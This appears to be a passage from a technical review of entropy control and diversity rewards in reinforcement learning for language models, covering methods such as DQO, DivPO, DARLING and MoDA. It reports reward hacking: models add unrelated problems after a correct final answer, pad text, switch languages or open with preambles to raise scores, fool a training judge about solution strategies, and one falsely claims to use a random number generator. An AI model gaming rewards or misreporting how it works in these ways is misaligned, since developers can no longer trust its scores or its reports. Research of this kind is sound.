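Wu and colleagues call the method "explosion-proof" on hard problems, but they prove only that, for one small update and with a whole answer treated as a single action, no other baseline between 0 and 1 would increase entropy less. The proof doesn't limit how far entropy can climb over many updates. Tests of each half of the method alone are more persuasive. With an upper clipping limit of 0.28, ignoring failures on hard problems gave nearly the full benefit. At 0.20, ignoring successes on easy problems helped more. Both results would be expected if the main danger is entropy explosion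 when clipping is loose and entropy collapse when it is tight.

### Rising entropy and the collapse of training

Entropy can also rise sharply when reward collapses. YSS and colleagues trained two 4-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, on mathematics and on questions that require searching tables and text. They counted a run as collapsed if its reward fell by more than half within 50 steps and stayed that low for at least ten. Runs collapsed in all four combinations of model and dataset they studied, between about step 160 and step 600, and entropy rose sharply each time.

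They report that the two changes coincide, so it is unclear how much warning a developer would get from watching entropy. The running total of their estimated entropy changes tracked measured entropy before the collapse, but it began to climb at about the same time as entropy did.

To test for causation, the researchers used the formula behind the first table in this section. One version of training skipped any token whose update would raise entropy by more than a threshold, and it stayed stable in all four combinations. Another version also skipped the updates that would lower entropy most, and it collapsed earlier than ordinary training every time. With Gemma 3 on mathematics, ordinary training began to collapse at about step 500 and the version with both filters at about step 250. The second filter serves as a control because skipping even more updates should have helped if the first filter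 had worked merely by making training gentler.

This is good evidence that updates that raise entropy contribute to collapse. The SIREN study supports the same conclusion, since the researchers raised entropy directly and the text became incoherent. However, YSS and colleagues deliberately chose settings that made runs collapse. Their upper limit of 9 lets a token become ten times as likely before clipping applies, compared with 1.2 or 1.28 times in normal use. The updates that the filter removes may also do damage in ways other than raising entropy.

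Entropy can also rise without harm. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports some runs with random rewards and no clipping in which entropy rose while validation scores improved. Whether rising entropy does harm probably depends on which tokens gain probability and how fast.

The filter also has a drawback in principle, because it blocks updates that raise the probability of a rare token that led to a correct answer. Clip-Higher is designed to allow these updates. The threshold therefore needs tuning too. For Qwen3 on the search questions, training stayed stable with a threshold of 0.1 but collapsed at about step 700 with a threshold of 0.2.

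YSS and colleagues also tested an older method that trains only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. On mathematics, the method prevented a complete collapse with Qwen3 but only delayed the decline with Gemma 3. In both cases, the benefit matched how well the method had slowed entropy growth.

Other recent interventions aim to do the opposite, selectively keeping entropy from falling too far. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) loosens the upper limit for rare tokens and tightens it for common ones, which made entropy rise steadily. *Long-MDR* (2026) keeps the bonus weak until entropy has been falling for some time and the reward has stopped improving. Training then returns to a checkpoint from before the collapse and continues with a stronger bonus and a lower learning rate. The paper argues that a strong bonus from the start would interfere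 with learning while the model is still exploring enough by itself.

Verma had the most success with Clip-Cov, which identifies tokens with both unusually high probability and unusually high advantage and skips the update for a small fraction of them, two in 10,000 in Verma's run. Updates on these tokens lower entropy most reliably. A plain bonus had made entropy either collapse or explode, and Clip-Higher had only delayed the collapse. With Clip-Cov, entropy fluctuated and then fell slowly, from about 0.73 to about 0.64 by step 750. Results elsewhere are mixed. Clip-Cov beat Clip-Higher on AIME 2024 in Wu and colleagues' tests, 42.4% to 39.7%, but in the SIREN study it averaged 43.0% for single answers, slightly less than the model's 44.2% without it.

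## How models game rewards for different answers

Some rewards for departing from the data distribution score whole answers, unlike entropy bonuses, and favour answers that are rare or differ from the rest of a batch. These rewards need a measure of difference, and a model can often score well on that measure without changing the ideas in its answers.

### Penalising the dull reply

In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, an early example from chatbots, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a network on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. Its top reply to each of "What are you doing?", "what is your name?" and "How old are you?" was "I don't know". That phrase fits almost any question and appeared in 0.45% of the subtitle sentences, which is a lot for one phrase. "My name is John" fits few questions, and its probability is lower because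 the same reply could be given with any other name.

A chatbot of this kind normally picks the reply T with the highest log p(T|S), where S is the user's message. Li and colleagues subtracted a penalty for replies that are common whatever the message:

log p(T|S) − λ log p(T)

The weight λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose "I don't know" has a probability of 4% as a reply to "What is your name?" and 0.5% as a reply in general, while "My name is John" has probabilities of 1% and 0.01%. With λ = 0.5, the dull reply scores −0.57 and the specific one scores 0, so the specific one ranks higher.

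The penalty also rewards garbled sentences, because they are rare too. A garbled reply with a p(T) of one in 10²⁰ gains 23 points from the second term. It then beats "My name is John" unless the first term gives the garbled reply a probability below one in ten billion. In theory, the first term should rule out such replies when λ is below 1, but Li and colleagues found that their system tended to choose ungrammatical replies that the first term hadn't penalised enough.

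The fix was to apply the penalty only to the first few words of a reply. The first words largely determine the rest of the sentence, so penalising a dull opening is enough to prevent most dull replies. The ungrammatical stretches tended to come later, especially in long sentences, and the penalty no longer applied there. On film dialogue, the ratio of distinct word pairs to output length rose almost fivefold, from 0.014 to 0.066, and the replies also matched the real ones more closely.

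A second version instead avoided the problem by having the ordinary model write a list of candidates, which were generally grammatical. A reverse model then favoured the candidates from which it could best predict the user's message. This works only if the list contains something interesting. *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?*, a 2018 review, describes later methods that tried to make the lists more varied.

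Li and colleagues used these formulas to choose replies, not to train the model. The ungrammatical replies therefore came from a search through a few hundred candidates. Training against a similar score is a much stronger search, because the model changes to produce whatever scores well.

### Rewarding unlikely proofs

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, added a reward for rarity when training a model to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. Ordinary GRPO training made the model better than the original when it had up to 16 attempts per theorem, but worse when it had several hundred. The researchers traced this to a bias in the updates, which usually raised the probability of correct proofs that were already likely but almost never raised the probability of the least likely ones.

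Rare proofs matter when a model gets many attempts. If a model has a 1 in 512 chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, raising that chance by a fifth increases its chance of at least one success in 512 attempts from 63% to 70%. If it already succeeds half the time, the same improvement makes almost no difference over 512 attempts.

The unlikeliness reward ranks the G proofs in a group by probability, with 0 for the likeliest:

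r = R · (1 − 0.25 · (G − rank)/G)

R is 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't. In a group of 32, the likeliest proof gets a reward of 0.75 if it is correct, the least likely gets 0.99 if it is correct, and any wrong proof gets 0. Before adjusting the rewards, He et al. also skipped any group whose proofs were all right or all wrong. This avoids the difficulty with DIVER, where GRPO's rescaling could turn a tiny diversity bonus into the entire training signal for a problem.

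During one pass through 9,600 theorems, the original model proved 7,707 and ordinary GRPO proved 7,860. The best version with the unlikeliness reward proved 8,065, though it succeeded slightly less often when given only one or two attempts. That version also had a stronger KL penalty and made two updates per batch. With those two changes but no unlikeliness reward, the model proved 8,008, so the reward accounts for a fairly small part of the gain.

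Lean limits how far a model can game this reward because it rejects nonsensical proofs. But it would still accept a familiar proof with a few needless but valid steps added, and that proof could count as rare.

### From average distance to volume

A model's own probabilities don't measure meaning, so other methods compare embeddings. *DRA-GRPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides each answer's reward by 1 plus the sum of its similarities to the other answers in the group. In a group of six, a correct answer with a similarity of 0.9 to each of the others keeps 18% of its reward, while one with a similarity of 0.5 keeps 29%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 54.8% to 56.7%.

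The paper justifies the method partly by reporting that, for more than 80% of prompts, there was no significant correlation between how much two answers differed in meaning and how much they differed in reward. This is weak evidence, because a test on a handful of answers per prompt has little power. The result also counts against the method, since if difference is unrelated to quality, rewarding difference doesn't help the model find better answers.

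A reward based on the average pairwise distance between answers can be higher for two answers given twice than for four different answers. Take distance to be 1 − s, where s is cosine similarity, and suppose four answers consist of two pairs of duplicates, with a similarity of 0 between the pairs. Four of the six comparisons give a distance of 1 and the other two give 0, for an average of 0.67. Four distinct answers that all have a similarity of 0.4 to one another average only 0.60.

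Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, proposed Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO) to avoid this. DQO arranges the similarities in a matrix L, with a row and a column for each answer, and measures diversity by its determinant. The determinant equals the squared volume of the shape that the embedding vectors span. With two vectors of length 1, the shape is a parallelogram:

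det L = 1 · 1 − s · s = 1 − s²

This is 0.19 when s is 0.9 and 0.99 when s is 0.1. With more answers, one exact duplicate flattens the shape and reduces its volume to zero. In the example above, the determinant is 0 for the two pairs of duplicates and 0.48 for the four distinct answers, so the distinct answers now correctly rank higher.

DQO adds α log det L to the sum of the answers' quality rewards. The logarithm falls without limit as two answers become alike, so a single near-duplicate can outweigh the rest of the objective. DQO therefore adds the identity matrix I to L, which adds 1 to each diagonal entry. For two answers, the determinant becomes 2 · 2 − s², or 4 − s².

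| Similarity s | det L | log det L | log det(L + I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | −0.01 | 1.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | −1.66 | 1.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | −3.92 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 0 | −∞ | 1.10 |

Adding the identity matrix also weakens the diversity term. Two identical answers score only 0.29 less than two answers whose vectors are at right angles. Adding 0.1 to the diagonal instead of 1 makes the gap 1.75, about six times as large.

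Chen and colleagues tried that smaller number on Dolly, a set of general instructions. The share of distinct four-word sequences in the answers rose from 69% to 96%, but the quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44. When they also halved α, the quality score recovered to 6.04. So a term that looks like a numerical safeguard also kept the diversity reward from outweighing quality.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a simpler remedy for clustering, which is to reward each answer for its distance from the nearest other answer. Duplicate answers then get no reward, however far they are from the others.

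### Two favourite cities

Chen and colleagues trained three models: one without a diversity reward, one with the average pairwise distance as the reward, and one with the determinant. They then drew 100 answers from each model to a request to recommend a city to visit and give a reason.

| Training | Cities recommended |
|---|---|
| GRPO without a diversity reward | Tokyo 97, New York 3 |
| Average pairwise distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 |
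| Determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, seven others once each |

When the reward used the average distance between answers, two cities, New Orleans and Asheville, made up 85% of the answers. One would expect this from a reward that two distant clusters can satisfy. The two cities don't seem especially far apart as destinations, but the model also had to give a reason, and differences between the reasons may account for some of the distance.

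The determinant did better, although counting cities exaggerates the gain. Eleven cities appeared instead of four, but seven of the eleven appeared only once. When cities are weighted by how often they came up, as in the effective number of methods in the discussion of entropy, the three models recommended the equivalent of 1.1, 3.0 and 4.6 cities. The determinant removes only one easy way to look varied, and it doesn't measure whether Budapest is a better suggestion than Tokyo.

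### The right answer and then something else

The second failure occurred with the determinant itself, on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The quality reward depended only on a correct final answer. The model learned to solve the problem first, which earned that reward, and then to add unrelated text, which made its answers differ from one another.

In one problem, Gretchen had 70 gold coins, 30 more than her silver coins, and the model had to find the total. It correctly worked out that she had 40 silver coins and 110 coins in all, and marked 110 as its final answer. It then wrote a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5 and began to solve it.

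The correctness check covered only the final answer, while the diversity score used an embedding of the whole response, so the added text could raise the diversity score without risking the correctness reward. Song and colleagues guarded against the reverse problem, "bonus hacking", in which a model attaches a new answer to the same reasoning.

Chen and colleagues first tried multiplying the diversity term by the similarity between the answer and the prompt, so that off-topic text would be rewarded less. The model then added text that was superficially on topic. When asked how many hours Bobby spends on lunches and breaks at the office over five days, it correctly answered 5, then invented and solved a problem about how long Bobby has to walk his dog after each meal. The new problem shared a name and a subject with the prompt, which evidently made it similar enough to be rewarded.

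The researchers report that the behaviour didn't occur when they replaced the correctness check with a reward model that scores the whole response, since irrelevant text then lowers the quality reward. DQO solved 76.3% of GSM8K problems with one attempt and 91.2% with ten, compared with 76.8% and 87.9% for GRPO. In the same comparison, the unlikeliness reward produced by far the most varied wording, with 86% of four-word sequences distinct compared with 32% for GRPO, but it solved only 80.4% of the problems in ten attempts.

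The fix has a drawback, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Developers like to train reasoning on checked answers because a checker is hard to fool, and DQO gives up that advantage. Cutting off everything after the final answer before computing the embedding would block this trick and keep the checker. But a model could put the padding before the answer instead, as DIVER's extremely long answers suggest.

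### Other tricks, and a reward model that fell for one

*Forty Shades of Blue* reports several similar cases from general chat. Its method, MoDA, has one model answer each prompt in six numbered roles and rewards the answers for differing from each other. Switching languages and padding answers both raised measured diversity, so MoDA penalises language mismatch, excessive length and leaked role labels. In some runs without the language penalty, the model mixed languages and quality fell.

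Training on diversity alone gave the most varied answers in the study, but accuracy on general benchmarks collapsed when the model answered in its roles. When the reward simply added quality and diversity, a weight of 1 on diversity achieved little, while weights of 10 and 100 raised diversity a lot but reduced accuracy. MoDA instead rewards difference only above a quality threshold, which the next section examines.

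Scoring the whole response didn't prevent all reward gaming in MoDA. Its reward model tends to give long answers higher scores, and GLM-4-9B learned during training to open with needless preambles such as "As a model...". Its quality score on NoveltyBench, a test of varied answers, fell from 4.14 to about 2.7. Deleting the preambles recovered only about two fifths of the loss, raising the score to 3.3, so something else had also got worse.

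Even when a model doesn't appear to be gaming the reward, its answers can be less varied than their score suggests. As an example of success, the paper shows six answers from each model to a request for a well-received book. The original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* every time. The trained model named six different books, but four had "night" in the title (*The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*). This is only one prompt, but it suggests that the model may have learned a new repetitive pattern that embedding distance doesn't penalise.

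### What each measure misses

In 2015, when Li and colleagues added a standard method for avoiding repeated words, their system produced pairs of answers that differed in wording but not in meaning, such as "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue".

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, studied the same problem in mathematics. They count two correct solutions as different approaches if the solutions use different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or represent it differently, for instance with coordinates instead of classical geometry. People with engineering-related degrees used this definition to label 80 pairs of solutions and agreed with each other on 80% of them.

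Common measures often disagreed with these labels, for two reasons. First, correct solutions to the same problem share a lot of text whatever their approach, because they restate the same conditions and format the answer the same way. Word overlap was 61% in the median problem, so the part that shows the approach has little influence on the score. Second, small changes of wording have a large influence. Rewriting y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0 changes nothing mathematically, but light rewording of this kind was enough to make solutions with the same approach score as farther apart than solutions with different approaches.

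The measures could usually distinguish a set with one approach from a set with two, but they were much less reliable at distinguishing two approaches from three, or three from four. A training reward would have to detect these further increases to keep widening the range of approaches.

| Measure of difference | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Probability under the model | A familiar idea in unusual words still counts as rare |
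| Shared word sequences | A paraphrase still counts as different |
| New equations | A rearranged equation still counts as new |
| Embedding distance | Shared set-up hides a new method, and irrelevant text adds distance |
| The strategy that the model says it used | The label may not match the solution |
| Groups made by a language model judge | Solutions may differ only by that judge's standards |

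To test whether this matters in training, Lee and colleagues retrained two Qwen2.5 models with GRPO, DQO and two versions of DIVER. They used GPT-5.2 to group correct solutions by approach. GPT-5.2's judgments matched the reference labels on 85% of the human-labelled pairs. In the table, "Approaches" is the expected number of different approaches among 16 correct solutions to a problem, and accuracy is for single attempts at olympiad problems.

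| Training | Approaches (3B model) | Accuracy (3B) | Approaches (7B model) | Accuracy (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 15.2% | 1.96 | 19.1% |
| GRPO | 1.79 | 27.8% | 1.76 | 37.1% |
| DQO | 1.85 | 26.5% | 1.51 | 31.9% |
| DIVER, rewarding different wording | 1.52 | 28.2% | 1.52 | 38.4% |
| DIVER, rewarding new equations | 1.88 | 29.3% | 1.57 | 39.4% |

The larger model used fewer approaches when trained with any of the three diversity rewards than when trained with GRPO alone. The smaller model used slightly more with two of them. DIVER kept its own measures of diversity high, but 80.6% of the late gain in varied wording came from solutions that used the same approach. DIVER was also more accurate than GRPO in every case, so a diversity reward can help for reasons unrelated to new approaches. DQO was less accurate than GRPO on both models.

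### Asking a judge to count strategies

Training can also reward the number of strategies directly, for example by having the model name the strategy it uses. *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026) does this for industrial optimisation problems and gives larger bonuses to correct solutions with underused strategies. A model could get such a bonus by changing only the name, so simple rules check the declared strategy against the solution's content. The method gives no diversity reward to a solution that fails the check. It also excludes that solution when counting how common each strategy is, so that false labels don't change the bonuses of correctly labelled solutions in the group.

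A second language model can also sort the solutions. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) uses one to read the full reasoning and group attempts with the same high-level plan, then gives more weight to correct attempts from small groups. Paraphrases should end up in the same group, but a judge can still mistake different wording for a different method. When Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to rate the variety of GSM8K answers, it gave DQO 0.5 and GRPO 0.2, and its explanation listed phrases such as "Let's denote the total number" as signs of a broader range of strategies.

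Lee and colleagues tested what happens when a model trains against such a judge. They added a judge based on the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to DIVER and gave each correct solution a bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of solutions in its group. They used GPT-5.2 as a second judge that was not involved in training.

The Qwen judge counted 18% fewer approaches after training, down from 2.03 to 1.66. GPT-5.2 counted 38% fewer, down from 2.30 to 1.43, well below the 1.79 that remained after GRPO without any diversity reward. The researchers conclude that the model learned to write solutions that only the judge used in training would count as different.

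Part of the gap between the judges may have another cause, because GPT-5.2's count also fell more than Qwen's under plain GRPO, by 22% compared with 16%. The experiment also used only one 3-billion-parameter model, and a stronger judge might be harder to exploit. But two other bonus formulas gave the same pattern. With one of them, the judge used in training counted 1.79 approaches, compared with 1.70 after plain GRPO, while GPT-5.2 counted 1.50, compared with 1.79. A developer who checked only the training judge's counts would have concluded that the reward had worked.

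## Rewarding difference only when the answer is good

A measure of difference can't separate good unusual answers from bad ones, even if it captures meaning well. Training therefore also needs a quality score and a rule for combining the two scores. The choice of rule matters because, given the same scores, one rule can favour a good answer and another can favour nonsense.

### Adding, multiplying and gating

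Suppose a judge scores three answers from 0 to 1 for quality and for difference from other answers. The reward in the last column is the quality score, plus the difference score if quality is at least 0.5.

| Answer | Quality | Diversity | Sum | Product | Gate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good but ordinary | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 1.0 |
| Nonsensical | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| Mediocre but unusual | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.27 | 0.3 |

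Adding the scores ranks the good answer last. Weighting diversity below about 0.71 would rank that answer first, but the right weight depends on how widely each score varies, which differs between prompts and changes during training.

Multiplying the scores ranks the good answer above the nonsensical one, but it ranks the mediocre answer above both. The ranking also depends on where zero falls on the quality scale. A reward model's predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 1 to every quality score doesn't change those predictions. In the example, though, it would raise the nonsensical answer's product to 1.10 and the good answer's to only 0.36. When quality scores are negative, the effect of diversity reverses, and the more unusual of two equally bad answers gets the lower reward.

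With the gate, only the good answer earns a diversity reward. At or above the threshold, however, the total reward is still quality plus diversity. An answer with a quality of 0.5 and a diversity of 0.9 would score 1.4 and beat the good answer. The gate therefore sets a minimum quality but doesn't stop a model from giving up quality above that minimum. The reward also jumps at the threshold. If the judge scored the same answer 0.49 instead of 0.5, its reward would fall from 1.4 to 0.49.

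When a program checks the answers, quality is either 0 or 1, so multiplying the reward for difference by quality leaves wrong answers with no reward. DIVER similarly gives its bonus only to correct answers.

### DivPO: choosing unusual answers above a threshold

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, use a threshold to select training examples. Their method, DivPO, builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. Each pair has a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r, and the loss is

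−log σ(β log[π(y_c)/π₀(y_c)] − β log[π(y_r)/π₀(y_r)])

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and π₀ is the reference model. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. DPO usually pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. DivPO picks the pair differently:

1. Sample many answers to a prompt and score them with a reward model.
2. Put answers in the top ρ percent of the score range in one pool and answers in the bottom ρ percent in another.
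3. Choose the most unusual answer from the top pool and reject the most typical one from the bottom pool.

If the scores run from 2 to 12 and ρ is 30, the top pool contains the answers that score at least 9, and the bottom pool contains those that score at most 5. With ρ = 0, the method is the same as DPO, and with ρ = 50, every answer is in one of the pools. Because the threshold is relative to the batch, the top pool always contains at least one answer, even if all of them are bad.

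In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B listed five words for a story with a given title. The researchers sampled 100 lists for each of 5,000 titles and counted a list as unusual if the model gave it a low probability. They then tested the trained models on 1,000 other titles, with 16 lists for each.

| Training | Different words in 16 lists | Average quality score | Win rate against original model |
|---|---|---|---|
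| None | 47.8 | 0.118 | – |
| DPO | 31.1 | 0.176 | 84% |
| DivPO, ρ = 1 | 26.2 | 0.175 | 88% |
| DivPO, ρ = 10 | 34.3 | 0.172 | 84% |
| DivPO, ρ = 30 | 54.3 | 0.165 | 68% |
| DivPO, ρ = 50 | 72.1 | 0.145 | 40% |

At ρ = 10, DivPO produced slightly more variety than DPO at about the same win rate. Larger gains in variety came with lower win rates. Lanchantin and colleagues describe the result at ρ = 30 as 74.6% more diversity than DPO for a 6.4% loss of quality, but the win rate fell by 16 points. At ρ = 50, the model won only 40% of comparisons with the original model, yet its average score was still higher. This is probably partly because the researchers gave a score of zero to any list that didn't have five words, which would pull down the original model's average. They added this rule because the reward model didn't penalise lists of the wrong length.

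Choosing improbable words also harms the writing in ways that barely affect these scores. The researchers had the original Llama model write stories around each trained model's keywords. One published story based on DivPO's keywords contains the phrases "luminesce interventions" and "Echter harmonies". The 16 stories for that title averaged 0.175 on the reward model, compared with 0.180 for the stories based on DPO's keywords.

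In a simpler task, the model had to generate a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation, and the only quality condition was a valid format. The original model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. Among 10,000 outputs, the average number of distinct values per attribute was 24% of the number of valid outputs for the original model, 9% after DPO and 54% after the best version of DivPO. Both trained models were trained on fresh samples generated during training. Almost all of DivPO's outputs were valid, but a format check would also accept a city that doesn't exist.

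### DARLING: multiplying quality by difference

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, multiply the two scores during reinforcement learning. Their method, DARLING, uses a classifier to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers in its group that differ from it:

reward = quality × (number of different answers / number of other answers)

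In the paper's example, a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them rely on the double meaning of "bug". Each "bug" joke differs from two of the other three jokes, so its diversity is 0.67, while the other two jokes each have a diversity of 1. If all four had a quality of 6, the reward would be 4 for each "bug" joke and 6 for each of the others.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's on the AlpacaEval benchmark, with a correction for answer length. It also shows how many different answers each model gave per prompt on NoveltyBench.

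| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 45.6% | 3.53 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |

DARLING kept the original model's variety while improving its answers more than training on quality alone did. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, it also increased variety, from 2.95 different answers to 4.26. The diversity figures are probably somewhat inflated, because DARLING's classifier was trained on the same human labels as NoveltyBench's own classifier. A model that exploited errors in one classifier might also score well on the other. DARLING's classifier matched human judgments on 78% of held-out pairs.

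The advantage of multiplying over adding turned out to be small. Li and colleagues tested adding the scores after rescaling each one by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. That version won 53.2% of AlpacaEval comparisons and gave 5.23 different answers. The worked example suggests why the gap was small. After the same rescaling, adding ranks the answers in the same order as multiplying, with the mediocre answer at 0.22, the good one at −0.05 and the nonsensical one at −0.18.

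Whether to keep GRPO's division by the standard deviation mattered much more than whether to use a sum or a product. The division can enlarge differences that are only noise in the reward model. When DARLING included this step, the model gave only 3.35 different answers.

On competition mathematics, where the quality score was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, DARLING raised the average single-attempt accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 23.4% with GRPO to 26.9%. The share of problems solved within 128 attempts rose from 53.4% to 61.0%. But measuring diversity by four-word sequences instead of meaning lowered single-attempt accuracy to 22.5%. The model had learned to switch languages or to write about itself. In one case, it gave its final answer and then added sections on what it had learned and how difficult the problem was. As with DQO, a condition on the final answer didn't restrict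 the text after it.

Some of the published successes are also questionable. When told to name a single shop that sells leather wallets and leave out its "whole thought process", the original 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" four times. The trained model named three different shops in four answers, but justified each at length. When asked to pick a number, the trained model gave three different numbers in four answers, and in three of those answers it attributed the number to a cryptographically strong random number generator, which a language model doesn't have. Training on quality alone might have produced the same behavior, but the quality score evidently didn't prevent it.

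### MoDA: a threshold for each prompt

MoDA, the six-role method that *Forty Shades of Blue* introduced in September 2026, puts a gate inside the reward:

r = m · tanh((s − τ)/w) + 100 · g · d − penalties

Here s is the reward model's score for the answer, and τ is the threshold. The gate g is 1 if s is at least τ and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards quality but always stays between −m and m, so a very high score adds little. The diversity score d is the distance to the nearest of the other five answers:

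d = min (1 − cosine similarity)/2

The threshold comes from the frozen starting model. Before training, the reward model scores five of that model's answers to each prompt, and the method sets

τ = s_min + α(s_max − s_mean)

The width w grows with the gap between the mean and the minimum. A separate threshold for each prompt makes sense because a reward model's scores aren't necessarily comparable across prompts. For example, a score of 4 might be poor for a recipe but excellent for a poem.

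However, the gate can pass answers that are worse than the starting model's average. Suppose the five answers score 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and α is 0.5. The threshold is then 2 + 0.5 × (8 − 5) = 3.5, so a new answer that scores 4 passes, although the starting model averaged 5. An answer that scores 3, close to the model's worst, fails.

The penalties cover length, language and leaked role labels, and the length penalty starts at 512 tokens. The language penalty was at least 100 times heavier for GLM-4-9B, which often switched languages, than for Qwen3-8B.

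The main comparison used Qwen3-8B without written reasoning, on held-out open-ended requests from the dataset behind *Artificial Hivemind*. Embedding diversity is 1 minus cosine similarity, averaged over pairs of answers. The next column comes from a separate classifier that estimates whether two answers differ in meaning. Accuracy is averaged over seven general benchmarks.

| Training | Embedding diversity | Classifier diversity | General accuracy |
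|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.132 | 0.400 | 62.9% |
| DARLING, on MoDA's prompts | 0.203 | 0.430 | 57.9% |
| DivPO | 0.274 | 0.410 | 66.2% |
| MoDA | 0.482 | 0.472 | 73.2% |

MoDA's embedding diversity was 76% higher than DivPO's, but MoDA trains directly on embedding distance. On the separate classifier, the gain was 15%. The accuracy figures come from other tasks, which the models answered without role prompts, so they don't measure the quality of the varied answers.

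On NoveltyBench, which does score the varied answers, MoDA beat DivPO on both quality (5.47 to 4.87) and embedding diversity (0.470 to 0.380). However, Li and colleagues avoided that quality score because they considered it vulnerable to reward hacking. On scientific tasks, MoDA's hypotheses about datasets were far more varied than DivPO's but slightly worse, while its proposals for future papers were less varied and equally good.

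The version of Qwen3-8B that reasons before answering had more worrying results. Its embedding diversity reached 0.909, so answers to the same request had an average similarity of only 0.09, about as low as Schaeffer and colleagues found for unrelated prompts. The comparison is rough because different embedding models can give different values, but answers to the same request should normally be more similar than that. This model's quality score on NoveltyBench also fell from 4.90 before training to 3.39, so the gate had not preserved the quality of its varied answers.

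The ablations provide the best evidence for a gate. Accuracy in this table is on the same seven benchmarks, but with the role prompts.

| Reward | Accuracy with roles | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.6% | 0.145 |
| Quality only | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Diversity only | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Sum, diversity weight 1 | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Sum, diversity weight 10 | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Sum, diversity weight 100 | 5.4% | 0.970 |
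| Gated (MoDA) | 71.6% | 0.257 |

The gated reward remained accurate with a diversity weight of 100, while the sum had already failed at 10. This is consistent with DARLING's result, because a sum works much better when developers first put the two scores on the same scale. A gate makes that scaling less important. It also removes the diversity term when all the answers in a group are bad, so GRPO can't magnify small differences between them.

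MoDA's diversity is 0.257 here, much lower than its 0.482 in the main comparison and slightly below DivPO's 0.274. The researchers trained the ablation models for two passes through the data and the main models for four, which may explain the difference. If so, MoDA's lead over DivPO depends on the longer training.

### When the judge is wrong

All three methods rely on a judge to recognise bad answers, just as the Creative Adversarial Network relies on its discriminator. Training doesn't penalise a fault that the judge misses, and a diversity reward reinforces that fault if it also makes the answer unusual.

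A judge can give nonsense a high score even without a diversity reward. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write stories, with a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. In their baseline, which had no diversity reward, the judge scored each story against a fixed list of criteria. The training reward climbed almost to its maximum, but the win rate against the original model did not consistently improve. Some stories also contained non-English tokens. In one published example, the description of a reporter who "had covered small-town oddities for" continues with a string of symbols where the number of years should be.

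Motwani and colleagues also give a formula for how much a judge helps. If a judge picks one of two answers from the same model, the expected gain in true quality over a random pick is

gain = E[|Δ| · (q − ½)]

where Δ is the difference in true quality and q is the probability that the judge prefers the better answer. If two answers always differ by 0.4 and the judge is right 75% of the time, the gain is 0.1. If the judge is right half the time, the gain is zero, and at 40% it is −0.04. The researchers prove that, for a small and idealised training step that rewards answers for winning such comparisons, the change in true quality is proportional to this gain.

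The formula shows how a diversity reward can both help and harm. More varied answers may differ more in quality, which lets a competent judge gain more by choosing among them. But if the judge is wrong about unusual answers more than half the time, larger differences in quality increase the loss.

Developers often add a separate penalty for each fault they notice, as MoDA does for length and language. Researchers also added a penalty for gibberish to a system that tests chatbots and is rewarded for novelty. Such penalties help against known faults, but a model can still exploit a fault that nobody anticipated.

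Motwani and colleagues instead made the judge's task easier and changed the target during training. Their judge compares two stories on one criterion at a time, and a story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps, up to 13, with the newest getting half the weight. They chose this interval after finding that models trained on a single criterion kept improving on it, while the overall quality of their stories peaked at about step 100 and then declined.

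Three professional annotators, who each compared 500 pairs, preferred the resulting stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. The stories also repeated phrases less than the original model's or the baseline's. The researchers put originality last so that the model wouldn't become less coherent in pursuit of novelty, but three random orders of the criteria worked at least as well on their main story benchmark.

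They also tried adding a small bonus, with no quality gate, for stories whose internal representations in the model differed from those of the other stories in the group. Even with a better judge, the win rate against the original model fell from 73.9% to 60.0% on the main benchmark and from 69.3% to 48.9% on another. The score on a third benchmark, which rates stories on 18 criteria, rose slightly, from 80.9 to 82.2.

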